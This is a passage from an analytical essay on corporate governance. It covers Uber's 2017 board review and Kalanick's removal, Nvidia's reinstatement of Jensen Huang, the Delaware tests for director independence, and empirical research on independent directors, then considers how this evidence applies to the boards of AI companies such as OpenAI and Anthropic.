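The committee asked the lawyers to examine Uber's workplace in light of Fowler's allegations, decide whether its policies were good enough, and suggest how to put its commitment to diversity into practice. The lawyers interviewed more than 200 current and former employees and searched databases of over 3 million documents. They also ran anonymous online focus groups, which could reach employees who were afraid to give a law firm their names.

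The board voted unanimously on 11 June to adopt all the recommendations, according to Reuters' *Uber Board Adopts All Recommendations From Eric Holder Investigation* (2017). Two days later, Uber published the 13-page list in its *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017). The list omits the lawyers' findings, so the public could not learn from it whether the lawyers had confirmed Fowler's account.

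Under the recommendations, Uber would track complaints with proper software, train its managers, and drop company values such as "Always Be Hustlin'" that had served as excuses for bad behavior. Compliance staff would be able to reach the board's audit committee without going through the chief executive. One senior executive would take charge of the changes and report to the board within three months.

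The wording on Kalanick was softer. The board "should evaluate" whether to give some of his responsibilities to others and "should consider" an independent chair, so the directors could adopt every recommendation and still leave his power largely unchanged. The call for more independent directors was firmer, but the board could not fill the seats that Kalanick controlled.

A second law firm, Perkins Coie, investigated 215 individual complaints, and Uber dismissed more than 20 employees as a result. This inquiry led to most of the dismissals announced that June, while Covington's broader review produced most of the new policies.

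Kalanick announced a leave of absence on the day Uber released the recommendations, according to Elinfonet's *Internal Investigation and Recommendations to Uber on Workplace Environment*. The recommendations did not include a leave. His mother had died in a boating accident a few weeks earlier, and he gave his grief as one reason for stepping back, so it is hard to know how much the review influenced his decision.

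### Five investors and three board seats

A week later, Kalanick resigned. Fortune (2017) reported that Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had persuaded four other major shareholders to endorse a letter asking Kalanick to resign. The letter cited a trade-secrets lawsuit by Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and Greyball, a tool Uber used to deceive officials trying to catch drivers who broke the law. Neither was among the three subjects the special committee had given to Covington.

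The five investors held roughly 40% of the votes. Kalanick had about 16%, according to Stanford Law School, and some of his allies also held large stakes. He might have survived a vote, but Uber was losing billions of dollars and needed investors' goodwill. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but they made up less than a tenth of the workforce, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a similar petition.

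The review probably weakened Kalanick, since the board had just agreed to consider reducing his role. It is harder to argue that the review removed him, because the directors left him in the job after receiving the lawyers' conclusions, and the investors then forced him out over a wider set of complaints.

Kalanick still had influence over the board after he resigned. In June 2016, investors had agreed to create three new seats and let him fill them. When he lost the seat reserved for the chief executive, he appointed himself to one of the three. The other two were still empty.

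Benchmark, which owned about 13% of Uber, sued Travis Kalanick in Delaware on 10 August 2017 to remove him from the board and end his control of the seats, according to IBTimes UK's *Major Uber investor sues Travis Kalanick for 'selfish' fraud*. Benchmark claimed that it would never have approved the 2016 agreement if he had not concealed "gross mismanagement", Courthouse News reported. Kalanick's lawyers answered that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion, and that the dispute belonged in arbitration (Bloomberg, 2017). Two weeks after suing, Benchmark asked the court to stop him from filling the empty seats while the case continued. It said he was interfering in the search for a new chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick* (2017).

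At the end of August, the judge paused the lawsuit and sent the two sides to arbitration. No court decided whether Kalanick had deceived Benchmark.

On 29 September, Kalanick filled both seats without consulting the other directors. He chose John Thain, the former head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, and Ursula Burns, the former head of Xerox, whom Nadella would later suggest for OpenAI's board. Neither worked for Uber, so a stock exchange might well have counted them as independent, even though one party to the dispute had chosen them both.

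Four days later the board, now including Burns and Thain, voted unanimously for changes that reduced Kalanick's power. Every share would carry one vote, ending the extra votes that he, Benchmark and other early shareholders had. The board would grow from 11 seats to 17, so his three seats would count for less. Kalanick, who had appointed Burns and Thain, also supported the changes, so the vote cannot show whether they would have opposed him.

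The changes depended on an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. In November, Benchmark agreed to suspend its lawsuit and to drop it once the investment closed. Kalanick reportedly accepted that a majority of the board would have to approve anyone he chose to replace Burns or Thain. The investment closed in January 2018, and Benchmark dropped the lawsuit.

| What changed | When | What brought it about |
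|---|---|---|
| Uber dismissed more than 20 employees | June 2017 | Perkins Coie's investigation of complaints |
| The board adopted new policies on complaints, training and oversight | June 2017 | Covington's recommendations |
| Kalanick took leave | June 2017 | The review, his mother's death, or both |
| Kalanick resigned | June 2017 | The five investors' letter |
| Kalanick's votes and control of seats shrank | January 2018 | Benchmark's lawsuit and SoftBank's money |
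| Uber appointed an independent chair | July 2018 | Covington's recommendation, a year after the board adopted it |

SoftBank made the settlement easier by buying shares from both Benchmark and Kalanick. Each gave up some votes but turned part of a disputed investment into cash. A payment like this can settle a dispute between two owners, much as in Broughman's model of the tie-breaking director.

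### Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang

Uber's review finished before investors forced out its chief executive, but in November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, while lawyers were still investigating him. On 8 November, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, Nvidia announced an inquiry overseen by independent directors and said that the board had confidence in him. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former prosecutor, and his firm Wachtell Lipton. Huang resigned on 12 November amid reports of several affairs, one with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said that the board did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November the directors voted unanimously to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate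 Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that the directors had met with Huang and were satisfied with his candor, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that he posed no security risk. President Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them." His vice president and two cabinet secretaries had also pressed the board, according to Madhani and Rugaber (2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*), while thousands of people signed a petition and AI stocks fell. Trump reportedly dialed into a board meeting (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). On 4 December, Nvidia admitted that senior managers had failed to report relationships as its policies required, according to AsiaOne (2026, *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts*). Its investigators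 were still examining whether Huang's relationship had broken the law or company rules (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*). The directors' judgment of Huang may prove correct, but they made it before the investigation they had commissioned was finished.

### How Delaware courts test independence

An investor sued Nvidia's directors the same day, claiming they had breached their duties by reinstating Huang too early. The case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026) reports the allegation that at least half of the 11 directors cannot act independently of Huang. The proportion matters because a board normally decides whether its company should sue. A shareholder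 can generally bypass the board only by showing that at least half of its members are too conflicted, or too close to someone who is, to make that decision fairly.

The investor also wants Huang to give up pay and Nvidia to set up independent oversight of its compliance with export controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Governance Probe Delays 10-Q as Jennis Trust Trustee Files Derivative Complaint* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

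A board that faces such a suit can appoint a special litigation committee, which investigates and may ask the court to end the case. The leading decision on these committees is the Delaware Supreme Court's 1981 ruling in *Zapata v. Maldonado*. A shareholder had sued ten officers and directors of Zapata, an energy company, over a change to their stock options. Four years later, the board appointed two new outside directors to serve as the committee, and they concluded that the company should end the litigation.

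The court accepted that a board could give a committee this power. But it worried that directors might go easy on colleagues because they could imagine being sued themselves. It therefore set a two-step test. The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. Even if the company succeeds, the judge may then apply their own business judgment and let the case continue.

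This reverses the courts' usual presumption that directors acted properly. Like Zapata's committee, OpenAI's committee of Taylor and Summers consisted of two newly appointed directors looking into events from before their time. But Taylor and Summers were not asking a judge to end a shareholder's lawsuit, so they never had to prove their independence or explain their reasoning in court.

In 2003, the Delaware Court of Chancery showed how demanding the first step could be. Shareholders of the software company Oracle had accused chief executive Larry Ellison and three other directors and officers of selling shares on inside information. Oracle recruited two Stanford professors, who had not been directors at the time of the sales, to serve as the litigation committee. They interviewed 70 witnesses, wrote a report of more than 1,000 pages and recommended ending the case.

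The professors had no significant financial ties to the defendants, but one defendant also taught at Stanford and had once taught a member of the committee. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and was considering giving much more. The judge in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, Leo Strine, refused to end the case because Oracle had not proved that the professors would be unaffected by these connections. He did not find that they had acted dishonestly. He reasoned that people care about friendships and institutions as well as money.

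After further evidence, Strine ruled for the remaining defendants, including Ellison, in 2004. The professors' committee had reached much the same result, but it was not independent enough for others to rely on its word.

The outcome of a case can depend on which side has to prove its point about independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court considered directors who moved in the same social circles as the media entrepreneur Martha Stewart. The shareholder had to raise a reasonable doubt about their independence, and evidence of friendship was not enough. A company defending a special litigation committee has to prove that the committee is independent, so it might have lost on similar facts.

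Delaware changed its statute in March 2025. If the board of a listed company finds that a director is independent under the stock exchange's rules, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which he or she is not a party. An opponent needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. Supporters wanted more predictable rules, partly because some companies had reincorporated in other states. Critics said the change favored controlling shareholders.

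The amendment gives more legal weight to a board's opinion of its own members. Jones, for example, has been a director of Nvidia since 1993 (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 젠슨 황 퇴임에 창사 이래 첫 이사회 의장 선임*). Working alongside a founder for 33 years could affect a director's judgment, but the exchange's rules do not limit tenure. The amendment deals mainly with the approval of transactions and did not abolish the test in *Zapata*. It is less clear whether a judge would still give university ties as much weight as Strine did.

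### Do independent directors change decisions?

Directors rarely vote against a chief executive. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyzes the minutes of board meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and 99% of the time they considered only one option. But in 63% of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to vote as the chief executive wanted. A count of dissenting votes would miss most of this activity, as well as any proposal that a chief executive dropped because the directors were likely to object.

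Independent boards seem more willing to replace a chief executive who is failing. In *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988), Weisbach studied 367 companies listed in New York. Where outsiders held at least 60% of the seats, a chief executive's departure was more closely tied to poor performance. This could be because well-run companies choose more outsiders, rather than because the outsiders changed how the board acted.

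*Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) better separates the two explanations. When the stock exchanges began requiring independent majorities after Enron's collapse, some companies had to change their boards and others already complied. The paper compares the two groups before and after the rules and finds that forced CEO departures became more sensitive to performance at the companies that had to change. Because the rules applied to every company, the result is stronger evidence that independence itself had an effect.

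The evidence that independent boards improve companies' overall performance is weaker. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 large American companies and found that those with more independent boards did no better over the long run. Outside directors may be better at noticing that a chief executive has failed but worse at understanding the business, so that the effects cancel out.

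Investors nonetheless appear to value independent directors. In *The Value of Independent Directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) measured how share prices reacted when directors died suddenly. Companies cannot time such deaths, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on resignations. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died. That is a noticeable drop for the loss of one part-time board member, although it measures what investors believed the director was worth and not what the director had done.

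### Directors chosen by the person they oversee

A director's formal independence is weaker evidence of effective monitoring if the chief executive was involved in the appointment. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors at large American companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives were paid more and were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office were more effective monitors.

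Social ties matter too, as Strine suspected. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) covers the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2005. By the usual definition, 87% of their boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62% after also counting links to the chief executive such as a shared university, home region or military service. Boards that were independent by both measures paid chief executives less and tied the executives' jobs more closely to results.

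Chinese companies provide unusually direct evidence because their independent directors must disclose dissenting votes, and many of the companies have a controlling owner. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2016) found that these directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) examined individual votes from 2004 to 2012 and found that directors with more of their career ahead of them dissented more often, and that dissenters later gained more board seats. Directors can therefore have reasons to oppose the person who chose them, but loyalty to that person seems to stop many of them from doing so.

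Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that the problem is how independent directors are elected. A controlling shareholder can decline to reappoint an independent director who causes trouble, and the outside investors whom the director is supposed to protect can do nothing to help. They propose that outside investors elect some of the independent directors, or at least be able to veto their appointment and removal. These directors would have a special role when the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of other investors, such as when the controlling shareholder wants to sell an asset to the company.

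Some countries give minority shareholders a say in choosing directors. Italian law reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for minority shareholders' candidates. In Britain, since 2014, independent directors at many listed companies with a controlling shareholder have needed approval from the other shareholders as well as from shareholders overall. If the others refuse, the company can hold a second vote at least 90 days later in which the controlling shareholder's votes count as usual. Outside investors can therefore force a delay and attract some publicity, but they can't ultimately block the appointment.

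Opponents argue that such directors would divide the board into factions, and that funds owning shares in thousands of companies have little reason to choose them carefully. Founders might also keep their companies private to avoid the rule. Hamdani himself, writing with Zohar Goshen in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), had argued that a founder may need control to pursue a plan that investors cannot yet appreciate. The proposal partly answers this concern by leaving ordinary business strategy to the controlling owner. But strategy is hard to separate from private benefit, since a founder's pet project can be both.

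### What investigations lead to

*The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) traced 2,206 people whom American authorities had named as responsible for financial misrepresentation, and found that 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement action. The government had already decided to act in these cases, so they cannot show what a private investigation does by itself.

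The effect is smaller when companies correct their accounts without necessarily facing a fraud case. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2006) compared 146 such companies with similar ones that had made no correction. Within two years, at least one top manager had left 60% of the companies that made corrections and 35% of the others. The difference of about 25 percentage points may be connected with the accounting problem, and the rest of the turnover would probably have happened anyway.

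Special litigation committees are less lenient than their reputation suggests. Myers (2009), in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, found that the committees pursued or settled at least some claims in roughly 40% of cases. These committees know that a judge may review their work under *Zapata*, and a committee that doesn't expect such a review might be more lenient.

A company that investigates itself may also expect credit from regulators. In *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012), Files studied companies that had corrected their accounts. Cooperation, such as starting an independent investigation, made an SEC penalty more likely, perhaps because it gave the agency better evidence. But companies that cooperated paid smaller fines. Lawyers who advise a board to write little down therefore have a point about the legal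 risk, but the smaller fines weigh against that advice.

Companies are slow to regain trust after fraud. Farber (2005), in *Restoring Trust After Fraud*, followed 87 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud. Before they were exposed, they had fewer outside directors than similar companies. Three years later, they had caught up, and those that had improved their governance had better share returns. Even so, the companies had not attracted more financial analysts or large investors. Companies with better prospects may also have found reform easier, so the new directors may not account for all of the improvement in returns.

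### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The findings about who chooses directors probably apply best. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Of the ten other directors now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, only D'Angelo joined before then, so the other nine would count as co-opted by the measure in *Co-opted Boards*. The measure is crude because it treats Christiano, who has publicly warned about OpenAI and its competitors, the same as a friend of the chief executive. It is even less useful at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei has been chief executive from the start but a separate trust elects most of the board.

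Uber's review also seems relevant. Outside lawyers can improve how a company handles complaints, but they cannot take away a founder's votes. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI adopted a hotline and stronger conflict rules, the same sort of changes that Uber's review produced.

Investors are a less dependable check at AI companies. Benchmark turned against Kalanick when his conduct threatened an investment worth billions of dollars. Microsoft had a similar amount at stake in OpenAI and helped bring Altman back. Both were protecting their money, which would give them reason to oppose a chief executive who was bad for the business, but less reason to oppose one who was good for it and careless about safety.

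For the same reason, Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal would need different voters. At Anthropic, it could give public shareholders a say over directors whom the founders now choose, which would protect those shareholders from self-dealing. It would not protect people outside the company, and it might make it harder to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic's trust already uses the same basic method to serve its mission, though Bebchuk and Hamdani's directors would answer to many voters rather than a few trustees.

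Most of the research also measures success by share prices, profits or the dismissal of executives who performed badly. A director who delayed a dangerous but lucrative release would look bad by those measures. None of these studies can show whether independent directors make AI safer.

The legal tests apply more narrowly. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders who could force its directors to defend an investigation under *Zapata*. The attorneys general could ask similar questions, and shareholders in OpenAI Group or Anthropic could sue over decisions by those companies' boards. A board could also adopt the standard voluntarily by publishing the reviewers' ties to everyone involved and explaining why those ties would not affect the result. The Stanford professors' long report left out many of their own ties, and the shareholders' lawyers had to uncover them.
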